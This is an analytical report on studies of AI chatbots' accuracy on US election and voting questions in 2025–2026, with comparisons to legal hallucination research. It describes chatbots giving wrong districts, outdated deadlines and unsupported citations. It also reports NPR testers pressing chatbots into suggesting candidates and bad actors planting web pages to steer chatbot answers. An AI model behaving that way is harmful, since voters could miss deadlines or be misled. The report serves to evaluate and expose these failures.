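In a 2025 test described in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, researchers asked eight AI search tools to identify 200 news articles and credit the source. The tools were wrong on more than 60% of the 1,600 attempts. ChatGPT Search, the only one that answered all 200 questions, was completely right on 28% and completely wrong on 57%. The error rates are too old to apply to today's chatbots, but the task resembles looking for a county notice, because the tool has to find one particular page and a similar page from another publisher doesn't count.

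Chatbots also tend to use prominent pages in place of authoritative ones. States United examined 3,481 links that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave in answers to voters' questions in early 2026. State and local governments accounted for 41.5% of the links and Wikipedia for 12.3%. On questions about who was running for office, ChatGPT averaged five to seven Wikipedia links per answer. Both products almost never linked directly to a state election site in their answers about candidates, although states keep the official record of who has filed.

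### The Washington Post's 3,000 voter guides

In October 2026 the Washington Post published a much larger test, in which six chatbots wrote more than 3,000 voter guides using addresses in every county. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the findings. In 48% of cases the chatbot did not name the congressional district for the address. When it did, it was wrong 22% of the time.

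Out of every 100 guides, 48 named no district, about 11 named the wrong one and about 41 named the right one. Wilkins calls the 48% an error rate, but those guides omitted the district rather than stating a false one. The omission still matters because the district determines which candidates for the House of Representatives are on the ballot. A wrong district is worse, since the voter may research candidates who are not on their ballot and has little reason to check.

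Web search is badly suited to finding a voter's district. As with polling places, the answer usually has to come from an official lookup tool, and there may be no ordinary web page that gives the district for a particular house. A chatbot that can't use the tool should send the voter to it.

Chatbots can refer voters to official sites. When States United asked for the nearest polling place in a state, ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for other questions. But the polling-place questions gave no address, so there was an obvious reason to refer the voter elsewhere. The Post supplied addresses, which may have made a guess more likely.

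Some of the errors did not involve maps. ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri resident included a race for the US Senate, but Missouri had no Senate election in 2026. Senators serve six-year terms, and the state had elected one in 2022 and the other in 2024, so a model could have inferred this without finding any local page. A guide for Wyoming listed municipal candidates as candidates for federal office.

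The false information usually came from websites written by AI, according to Wilkins. The chatbots had found pages about the right place and subject, but those pages were wrong.

### How bad pages fill a data void

In 2018, Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd introduced the idea of data voids, which are search queries that return little or no relevant material, or only poor material. A search engine still has to rank something first, so a new page on an obscure subject may reach the top because it has almost no competitors, rather than the thousands it would have on a popular subject.

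A full list of contests on one rural county's ballot is a likely data void. The official version may be available only through a lookup tool, and few journalists have a reason to write their own. But with a language model, a website owner can easily produce a page for every county in the country. Search traffic is enough of a motive, even for an owner who doesn't want to deceive anyone. If the model invents a race, other chatbots can find the page, repeat the mistake and cite the page as a source.

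People can also plant false pages on purpose. De la Fuente and colleagues point to earlier work by their institute showing that hostile groups can influence chatbots by targeting subjects with few authoritative sources. *Google's AI Overviews are accurate 91% of the time* (Shopifreaks, 2026) uses a much less sinister case, that of a BBC podcast host, to illustrate how self-published blog posts can manipulate Google's AI summaries. These cases show that planting false pages can work, but not how often anyone does it to mislead voters.

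De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the citations in the June 2026 test show no evidence that anyone had successfully manipulated the training data. In answers to ordinary voting questions, 60% of the 9,757 citations were to government sources and about another 25% were to civic nonprofits. No chatbot tended to cite partisan sites.

That is reassuring about the questions they asked, but those were mostly about statewide rules, and only two of the 150 named a particular county. The Post's guides depended on information about individual places, where voids are more likely. The Post also ran its test closer to the election, when more machine-written guides may have been online. De la Fuente and colleagues warn against extending their results to very local controversies or less visible civic procedures.

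The two tests also measured different things. Counting citations by type of source can reveal a reliance on partisan sites, but it won't necessarily identify a bland, machine-written guide that gets the candidates wrong. Citations also reveal little about the training data, because they show which pages a chatbot linked to, not which texts it was trained on. Together, the results suggest that unintentionally inaccurate pages were a bigger problem for voters in 2026 than deliberately planted ones, at least in the answers examined so far.

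### When the pages do not contain the answer

A search often returns pages on the right subject that don't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. In their example, someone asks which country Ali lives in. Text that mentions only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

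Text can be sufficient under this definition and still be wrong. A sufficiency test would catch a page that lacks a deadline, but it would miss a page like Arizona's code section, which states a deadline that a later act has overridden.

Joren and colleagues found that models abstained less often when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely moved, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But the models also answered many questions when the text was insufficient, and in those cases they tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that require several linked facts. Writing a voter guide requires linked facts too, because the chatbot has to use the address to find the district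 and then the district to find the candidates.

These are old models, but Xie and colleagues later found a similar weakness in experiments that help explain it. They sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. Models declined to answer an unanswerable question 16–20% of the time when the search returned only supportive documents, and 89–99% of the time when it returned only documents indicating that there was no answer. Documents of the second kind made up just 13–22% of the search results, because people mostly write about what is known.

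Likewise, a county election office publishes the forms it uses but has no reason to publish a page saying that it doesn't have a notarised cure form. When a voter asks where to send one, a search will therefore return pages about curing, notaries and ballot envelopes, but nothing that contradicts the rumour.

When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind to the collection for each question, models withheld an answer only 3.6 percentage points more often. The new documents may have ranked too low, or the many others may have outweighed them.

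Requiring a model to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would prevent some correct answers. In tests by Joren and colleagues, leading models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the text was insufficient, mostly because they had already learned the answer. Abstaining should prevent fewer correct answers about obscure county rules, which a model is less likely to have learned.

### Combining the page with what the model knows

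Retrieved pages can also keep a model from using correct information it already has. *In RAG We Trust* (2026), a study of retrieval-augmented generation (answering from retrieved documents), tested a model that was told to answer only from the text it received. The model got 83.7% of questions right with no text and no such instruction, but about six points less with the instruction and ordinary search results. For example, it had learned that the quarterback Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but it replied that it had too little information when the search results didn't include this.

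When the researchers supplied three true passages on unrelated subjects, the model abstained on all 147 attempts. Joren and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, probably in large part because the instructions differed. A model restricted to the retrieved text will abstain when that text is irrelevant, even if it could answer correctly from its training, whereas one that may also use its training can supply a fact or a guess.

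A chatbot restricted to its search results will give voters an outdated answer if the county page it finds is outdated. A chatbot that can also answer from memory may find a page that explains ballot curing in La Paz County but omits the deadline, and then supply Florida's deadline. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists a similar error, in which a model did a calculation from its own financial knowledge when it should have replied that the documents were insufficient.

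A single misleading page is particularly hard to catch. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) simulated one by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, then mixing the passage with four others that contained no answer. Instructing the small models in the study to abstain in this situation was not enough.

In the same study, the task was much easier when several passages agreed. Replacing two of five useful passages with useless ones, with three still supporting the right answer, lowered accuracy on the questions the models answered only from 56.9% to 54.9%. When a model has a single passage and that passage has been altered, it can detect the error only if it already knows the right answer, in which case it had less need to search.

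A model can misread even a correct page. It could take the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature from Arizona's code and give it to a voter who forgot to sign. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* describes a case in which a model wrongly combined facts about two separate defendants. Software may also pass the model only part of a long document. An excerpt from the start of Arizona's 2024 act could easily leave out section 22.

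### Links that do not support the answer

Citations should let a voter catch these mistakes, but only if the linked page supports the answer. Oumi, an AI company, tested how often this is true of the summaries that Google shows above its search results. It saved each summary and the pages cited in it, then used one AI model to judge whether the answer was correct and another to judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence. People checked both models' accuracy. The study covered 4,326 searches on general subjects. Oumi ran it in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google switched to a newer model.

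The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the accuracy of AI Overviews rose from 85% with Gemini 2 to 91% with Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The 37% and 56% figures describe correct answers, although States United's report calls them error rates. Google responded that the study had "serious holes".

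Taken at face value, the figures mean that about 40 of every 100 answers were both correct and fully supported, down from about 54. The summaries became more reliable but harder to check. This may be because the newer model had learned more in training and relied less on the pages, though the study doesn't establish this. That would be reasonable for well-known facts, but for a county's deadline the page is usually a better authority than what the model learned in training.

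A voter also can't judge an answer by how many links it has or where they lead. The two most accurate chatbots in the June 2026 test were GPT-5.5, which gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sources, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sources. de la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and the number or type of citations, except that results were poor when there were none. An official link can lead to the old rule, as Arizona's code does, so a voter who follows it also needs to check which election the page is about.

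## What tests of chatbots on voting questions have found

In early 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI answered a set of basic voting questions without factual errors. In June, six chatbots gave incomplete, outdated or wrong answers to 29% of voters' questions in English. Another group of testers reported in May that more than a third of the election answers they checked contained factual errors. These results can all be correct because the testers asked different questions and marked the answers differently.

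### The first tests, in 2024

In January 2024, more than 40 people, including election officials, journalists and AI experts, tested five leading models on questions voters might ask. AI Democracy Projects (2024), which organised the test, built its own software to query OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The testers rated just over half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful.

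In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, testers judged more than 60% of the answers from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral inaccurate, and nearly half of Claude's. GPT-4 did best, with about 19% inaccurate, the testers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun. If each model gave 26 of the 130 answers, GPT-4 got only five wrong. One of these said that Texas voters could wear a MAGA hat at the polls, which they can't. Chatbots also sent voters to polling places that don't exist, PBS reported, and Llama 2 invented a service called "Vote by Text".

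Meta objected that the testers had used Llama 2 through developer access, and that the public used a different product. The models probably answered only from what they had learned in training, since developer access in early 2024 usually didn't include web search.

Later that year, the Center for Democracy & Technology tested five chatbots on a narrower subject, voting with a disability, and concluded that relying on them carried significant risks.

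Tests in Europe found similar problems. In May 2024 the German newsroom Correctiv reported that Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT-3.5 made up sources and gave inaccurate political information, including about that year's European elections. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes Correctiv's work and covers a test of three chatbots on the UK general election. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, questioned four models about state elections, including those in Thuringia and Saxony. It says its work made Copilot's safeguards in German more reliable, but poor access to data limited what it could learn about other chatbots.

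### Five tests before the 2026 midterms

The chatbots that Americans used in 2026 were much newer, and most could search the web. At least five groups tested them on elections.

States United tested chatbots in two rounds. In the first, it asked how to register and when the primary and general elections were. The second added questions about mail voting, polling places, candidates and vote counting.

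Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, only some of them about elections.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether chatbots would endorse false claims about elections. Its researchers based their prompts on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

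De la Fuente and colleagues tested six models on voting questions about ten states, in English and in Spanish. For each state, they asked 15 ordinary voter questions and five built around false or disputed claims, which produced 2,400 answers in total.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) had Dewey Square Group test seven products on questions from voters. NPR reported the October results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

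| Test | When | Products | Questions | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, round 1 | Sept–Oct 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Registration and election dates, six states | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, round 2 | Jan–Feb 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Wider range of basics, three states | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Election news | Nearly 36% |
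| Brennan Center | Feb–Aug 2026 | Six chatbots | False claims about elections | About 33% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Muse Spark | Voting rules, ten states | 12% (English), 18% (Spanish) |
| IFPG | Oct 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

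For the last two tests, the figures include outdated answers.

### What each test counted as an error

De la Fuente and colleagues first wrote a full answer to every question from official sources, including the deadlines and exceptions a voter would need. An AI model compared each chatbot's answer with the written one and listed possible faults. Seven analysts then marked the answers by hand. They counted an answer as incomplete if its core was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away.

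Of the English answers, 71% were rated accurate and complete, 16% incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% wrong in some other way. The share of faulty answers is therefore 29% if incomplete answers are counted as faulty and 12% if they aren't.

IFPG's 13.9% is close to that 12%, even though the two groups tested different products four months apart. IFPG also found that 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. De la Fuente and colleagues describe their whole 12% as potentially misleading, so a headline about "misleading answers" could give 5.9% or 12%, depending on whose definition the writer used.

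States United did not count omissions as errors. In the round with no errors, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Arizona's race had at least nine declared candidates, and every written answer about it was incomplete. ChatGPT's answers were incomplete less often for attorney general (35.7%) and secretary of state (28.6%).

Forum AI used much broader criteria and found that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Since only about 36% contained a factual error, at least 54% failed only on bias or sources. Both are reasonable to check in answers about political news, but they matter less to someone who wants to know when the polls close.

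The Brennan Center counted any factual error in a reply, even a small one in an otherwise sound rebuttal. In one example Ahmed gives, Claude correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Believing this would not harm a voter, so a test of voting logistics might have missed the error.

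Small error rates also add up in long answers. If a rebuttal contains 20 independent factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being correct, it has about a one in three chance of containing at least one error, which happens to match the Brennan Center's figure.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Part of the gap between 0% and 12% comes from the questions. States United asked "When is the general election in [state]?", which had the same answer in every state, and that answer was on a vast number of web pages. De la Fuente and colleagues asked similar questions, but also asked about signature mismatches, provisional ballots and what happens to undated ballots. Seven of their 15 questions covered the same topics in every state. They wrote the other eight specifically for each state, often about rules that had changed or might soon change, and consulted current and former election officials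 on whether voters ask such questions.

The choice of states can't explain the whole difference, because both groups tested Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. In Pennsylvania, de la Fuente and colleagues found outdated or inaccurate information in 16% of answers, while States United found no errors. None of States United's questions asked about the 2025 court ruling on undated ballots, which would have mattered only if a chatbot mentioned dating the ballot while explaining how to vote by mail.

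The choice of states affected the average, since error rates ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. De la Fuente and colleagues favoured states with recent changes or disputes, so a test of ten states with stable rules would probably have produced fewer outdated answers.

More local questions seem to be even harder for chatbots. In the Washington Post's test, when chatbots named a congressional district for an address, they were wrong 22% of the time. Before the midterms, Finn, Bell and colleagues found that generative AI tends to skew its answers towards the national level.

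The error rate rises from 0% for basic facts to 12–14% for state procedures and 22% for a fact about one address, as one would expect if errors become more common as fewer pages give the answer. This is fairly weak evidence, however, because the tests also differed in their products, dates and marking, and finding a district requires a lookup tool as well as a good page.

### Developer access, consumer products and dates

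In 2026, Anthropic raised the same objection that Meta had raised in 2024. IFPG had collected some of its answers through an API, the connection that developers use to build on a model, and Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. This weakens the objection, although the comparison was internal.

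Anthropic had reason to care about the method, because Claude did worst. It gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall rate of 13.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a voter would get from any particular chatbot. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. Late dates are more dangerous than early ones because a voter who trusts them could miss the deadline.

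Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. OpenAI's reply was mainly about a separate test by NPR, whose reporters posed as three New York voters and pressed five chatbots to say whom they should vote for. All five declined at first, but four gave lists of candidates to at least some of the voters after two or three prompts. OpenAI said the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That may be true of NPR's test, but in IFPG's test the chatbots made mistakes about deadlines without being pushed.

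De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through APIs, with web search switched on and the location set to the relevant state. Meta offers no comparable access, so they tested its model, Muse Spark, by typing the questions into the consumer chatbot by hand. Muse Spark gave the fewest complete answers of the six. This shows that a consumer product can score poorly, but finding out whether consumer products generally do better than APIs would require testing the same model both ways.

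Consumer products can also change during a test. On about 2 February 2026, partway through States United's second round, Google's AI began replacing its written answers to election questions with a bare list of links. All 79 answers that the testers collected from an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing took this form, as did many of those from a private browser window. Because a list of links makes no written claims, at least 79 of the 402 answers behind the 0% error rate could not have contained a factual error of the kind States United was looking for.

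ChatGPT's improvement is harder to dismiss because it kept answering in prose. At its earlier error rate of 8.2%, it would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of getting 100 independent answers all correct.

The date of a test matters because rules and products both change. Arizona's legislature moved the state's primary while States United was running its second round of tests, which changed the correct answer to one of the questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now had built-in voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. The June test was too early to measure the effect of this change.

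De la Fuente and colleagues also found that more expensive models did better. GPT-5.5 cost them an average of $0.175 per answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.017. Across both languages, 85.7% of GPT-5.5's answers were complete, compared with 51.3% of DeepSeek's. They infer that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get bad guidance, but their data don't really support this, because they tested the default models that each company offered for free, including GPT-5.5. The prices are what developers pay, and the comparison shows only that some free chatbots were much better than others.

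### Why the models failed together in Arizona

Ohio, Arizona and North Carolina had the lowest accuracy in the June test. All three have layered, conditional rules that changed recently, but the spread of the models' results differed greatly from state to state.

| Complete and accurate answers | Best model | Worst model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 70% | about 47% | 23 points |
| Ohio | 83% | 30% | 53 points |
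| North Carolina | 87% | 27% | 60 points |

De la Fuente and colleagues attribute the results in Arizona to a shortage of current, easy-to-find sources, but they attribute the results in the other two states to differences in ability.

Some simple arithmetic supports half of this. Each figure rests on 30 answers. If six equally good models each had a 60% chance of answering a question completely, luck alone would typically leave about 23 percentage points between the best and the worst. Arizona's gap is therefore no evidence of any difference between the models. The gaps in Ohio and North Carolina are far too big for luck. (The calculation treats the answers as independent, which isn't quite right, since every model got the same 15 questions.)

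The explanation is weaker for Arizona. GPT-5.5 scored lowest there, at no more than 70%, so at least nine of its 30 answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues illustrate the shortage of sources with an outdated deadline for fixing a signature, but that deadline can account for at most two of the nine, one in each language. The rest had other causes, perhaps more outdated pages or harder questions that needed more details.

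The current deadline was possible to find. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the only model that never gave the old one, so it either found a page with the new rule or at least avoided the old rule. A capable model can write a better search query and identify an outdated page, so a shortage of sources and a lack of ability are partly the same problem.

Seven of the 12 answers about voting in Ohio after missing the deadline for an address change were wrong or outdated, the same number as for Arizona's signature deadline. The average difference between the states may not hold for individual rules.

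A better experiment would give every model the correct official page and ask the questions again. If scarce sources caused the errors in Arizona, all six models should improve sharply there. The weaker models should still make many of the same mistakes in Ohio and North Carolina.

### The gap between English and Spanish

Every model did worse when de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions in Spanish. The share of complete and accurate answers fell from 71% to 55%.

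| Complete and accurate answers | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

With 900 answers in each language, a 16-point gap is much too large to be chance. The marking probably didn't cause it either, since the analysts reviewed 300 answers side by side from the questions where the two languages differed most.

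About 64% of the drop came from omissions. The Spanish answers were usually right on the main point but more often left out a deadline, the option of a provisional ballot or part of a list of accepted documents. This happened even on simple questions. When the researchers asked whether a voter in a given state could vote by mail, 77% of English answers were complete but only 42% of Spanish ones. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for only one of the ten states, Arizona.

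The Spanish answers left out details even though they were no shorter. Literal translation caused some of the problems, for example by obscuring the difference between a polling place and a county election office. A voter sent to the wrong one on election day could lose a lot of time.

Scarce sources seem to explain less of the gap between English and Spanish answers than they do of errors about an obscure county rule. The models cited government, nonprofit and other sources in similar proportions in both languages, and a model that gives a deadline in English can evidently find or recall it. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the gap arises mostly because models leave information out, not because they lack it, and so may not close as models generally improve. That is reasonable, but the models may have searched in Spanish and found thinner pages from the same kinds of source, which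 counting citations by type wouldn't reveal.

The gap also varied by state in a way that is hard to explain, with no strong link to the share of residents who speak Spanish. Minnesota's result fell the most, from 77% in English to 50% in Spanish, and Pennsylvania's fell from 82%, the best in English, to 57%.

### False claims that many people have debunked

The same six models did far better on the questions built around false or disputed claims about elections. They refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in four of 300 English answers and seven of 300 Spanish ones, and most of the rest were ambiguous. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark gave ambiguous answers most often, and no other model did so more than 4% of the time.

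The Brennan Center's researchers pressed the chatbots harder by posing as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioning the replies, but every chatbot kept disputing every theory. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that this was surprising because chatbots tend to end up agreeing with whoever is talking to them.

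This was already a strength in 2024, when the only question that all five models answered correctly in the AI Democracy Projects test was about the claim that the 2020 election was stolen. The testers thought the companies had probably set up filters to stop their models repeating conspiracy theories. De la Fuente and colleagues give more weight to the available sources. Journalists and fact-checkers have written about the best-known fraud claims for years, and news media made up 40% of the citations in answers to these questions. The two explanations could both be true, and neither test can distinguish their effects.

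The models did less well on general worries about voting machines or noncitizen voting than on specific past claims of fraud, as the coverage explanation predicts. In the clearest case, five of the six models failed to refute a question about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. This case is less convincing than it looks, because one of the two harvesting questions for that state begins with a true premise, the illegal harvesting in the 9th congressional district in 2018, which models were right not to refute.

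The gap between 91% on fraud claims and 71% on voting rules does not show the effect of having more sources, because the two scores measure different things. To refute a claim, a model only has to reject it, whereas a complete answer about voting by mail must include every deadline and exception that could cause someone to lose their vote. The grading also differed. An AI model graded the answers on fraud claims, and analysts who checked a 5% sample put the grader's accuracy at 92–100%.

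The Brennan Center's results depend heavily on the standard used to judge the answers. All the chatbots rejected the conspiracy theories, but half of their responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. One in three had a factual error, and one in three had broken links or misleading citations, so about one in six must have had both. These answers would have looked much worse if judged by the standard used for voting rules.

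Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down, according to Norden. Subjects can also lose authoritative sources in this way. The pages existed when developers collected their training text or when other websites linked to them, but a reader who clicks the link now has nothing to check the answer against.

Like de la Fuente and colleagues, Norden worries about new or very local rumours, which nobody has had time to debunk. Norden is still fairly optimistic because most new claims repeat old themes, such as a sudden delivery of ballots after the polls close. A false claim about a particular candidate has no such history. IFPG found that when testers asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally turned to less trustworthy sources.

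### How many people ask

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults on 12–18 October 2026 and found that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) lists candidates' positions and fact-checking among the most common purposes. Eight percent of the country's roughly 270 million adults is more than 21 million people, but the number who asked about deadlines or ballot rules must be smaller.

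People used chatbots much more for other purposes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey, found that about half of adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter did so every day.

Other figures depend heavily on the question's wording. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Up to 44% therefore do so at least occasionally, more than five times Pew's figure. But Verasight asked about politics in general, so someone who once asked a chatbot what a filibuster is could truthfully say yes to Verasight and no to Pew.

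Pew's 8% may also leave out people who read an AI answer without opening a chatbot. States United cites another Pew finding, that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above their search results. A voter who asks Google about registration may not think of the summary as a chatbot's answer, and Google can show a summary one week and not the next.

Estimates from companies are less helpful. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 questions about politics a week. A Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned the study behind it from an AI-marketing platform, and both have a commercial interest in campaigns taking chatbots seriously. Anthropic said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September, but that figure leaves out questions about how to vote.

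If one in five of Pew's 21 million asked a single question about voting procedure, and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, about 250,000 people would have received such an answer. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and many of those people would have seen the right date elsewhere, such as in the instructions that came with their ballot.

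## How other sensitive subjects compare

Chatbots make more mistakes about a county's election procedures than about the date of the general election, but the tests behind this comparison used different products and grading methods. Some studies of other subjects allow a fairer comparison because they test the same models with the same kinds of question on well-known and little-known parts of one field.

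### Famous cases and obscure ones

In the American federal system, district courts try cases, appeals courts review them, and the Supreme Court sits at the top. For *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues drew 5,000 cases from each level and asked four models, including GPT-4, questions such as who wrote the majority opinion and which earlier case it cited. The models hallucinated least about the Supreme Court and most about the district courts.

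Naming the court that decided a case was bound to be harder for district court cases, because the citation in the prompt was enough to identify the Supreme Court but not which of the 94 district courts had ruled. This can't explain the whole difference between court levels, which also appeared in the other tasks.

Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of cases that cite one another. For three of the four models they tested, errors fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile, so even within the country's most famous court, prominence mostly helped with the top tenth of cases.

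The D.C. Circuit is an exception. Lawyers generally regard it as the most influential appeals court, yet the models did worse on it than on any other. A court's influence among lawyers may be a poor guide to how often its cases appear in training text, which Dahl and colleagues did not measure directly.

Two of the study's other findings resemble the election errors. The models did worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and best on those from 1953 to 1969, so their knowledge lagged behind current law. They also credited a few justices with far too many opinions. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the well-known *Amistad* opinion.

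These models are long out of date, and they answered without search. The study is still useful for showing the kinds of errors models make, but its error rates are weak evidence of how today's products perform.

### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a public database of similar incidents. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

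The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, though the recent figures may still rise as more decisions come to light. The year's total is already 1,390, more than all earlier years combined.

The database counts the cases that courts noticed. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers legal decisions in cases where AI produced invented material, and that there are more fake citations than it includes. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without incident, so we can't calculate an error rate from the count. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

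A controlled experiment is less reassuring about models up to late 2025. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57%. The study tested no later models, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's view that the models of 2026 are better.

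The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other courts had cited the typical case in GPT-3.5's documents more than 500 times. For GPT-4o the figure was as low as 105. Obscurity can't be the only cause of the rise in errors, though, because GPT-4o cited the most obscure cases and also had the lowest error rate.

Invented cases are also easier to catch than real authorities cited for propositions they don't support. When *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used Charlotin's database, 933 of the 2,203 matters recorded there involved this second kind of error. It is similar to giving a Maricopa voter Florida's deadline, since the rule exists but doesn't apply.

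Demir tested how readily models make this kind of substitution. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to choose the right description from five. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. On these questions, six chatbot-style models picked a wrong description 38–86% of the time. The models ran at low reasoning settings or had no such setting, so more reasoning might have improved their results.

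### Legal research tools and the fifty states

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that commercial research tools that answer lawyers' questions from a database of real legal texts hallucinated on at least one query in six. Its earlier study of general chatbots found that they hallucinated on 58–82% of legal questions, so a database of good texts helped a great deal but left many errors.

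A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, produced more favourable results. In July 2025, it compared three specialised products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on 200 American legal questions. All four products were about 80% accurate, and their overall scores were five to nine points higher than the lawyers'. The overall score also covered citations and presentation, and Vals AI suspects the lawyers lost marks partly for being brief. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have removed some weak results.

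Scores were 14 points lower when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, except for ChatGPT, whose average did not change. Only 14 questions did, so one or two bad answers could noticeably change the result.

Unemployment insurance provides a larger test because every state has its own rules. The *LaborBench* benchmark covers these rules state by state. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and other leading models all scored below 70% on it, measured by F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. These models do well on many other legal tasks, so the difficulty seems to be keeping fifty sets of rules separate.

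People also find this task hard. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) explains that the benchmark's answers come from a comparison of state laws that legal experts spend almost six months updating each year.

### The right section and the wrong year

Arizona's cure deadline shows how a model can find the right section of a code and still give the wrong rule. The conditions for this mistake are common in Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cited law that the legislature had since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, and half of its cases from the 2010s had a cited section rewritten within five years.

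In one case, an insured woman died in Thailand without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected the claim in 2014 because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that applied today's law to the case found that the sister was entitled to the money, while one that applied the law in force at the time found that she was not, as the court had.

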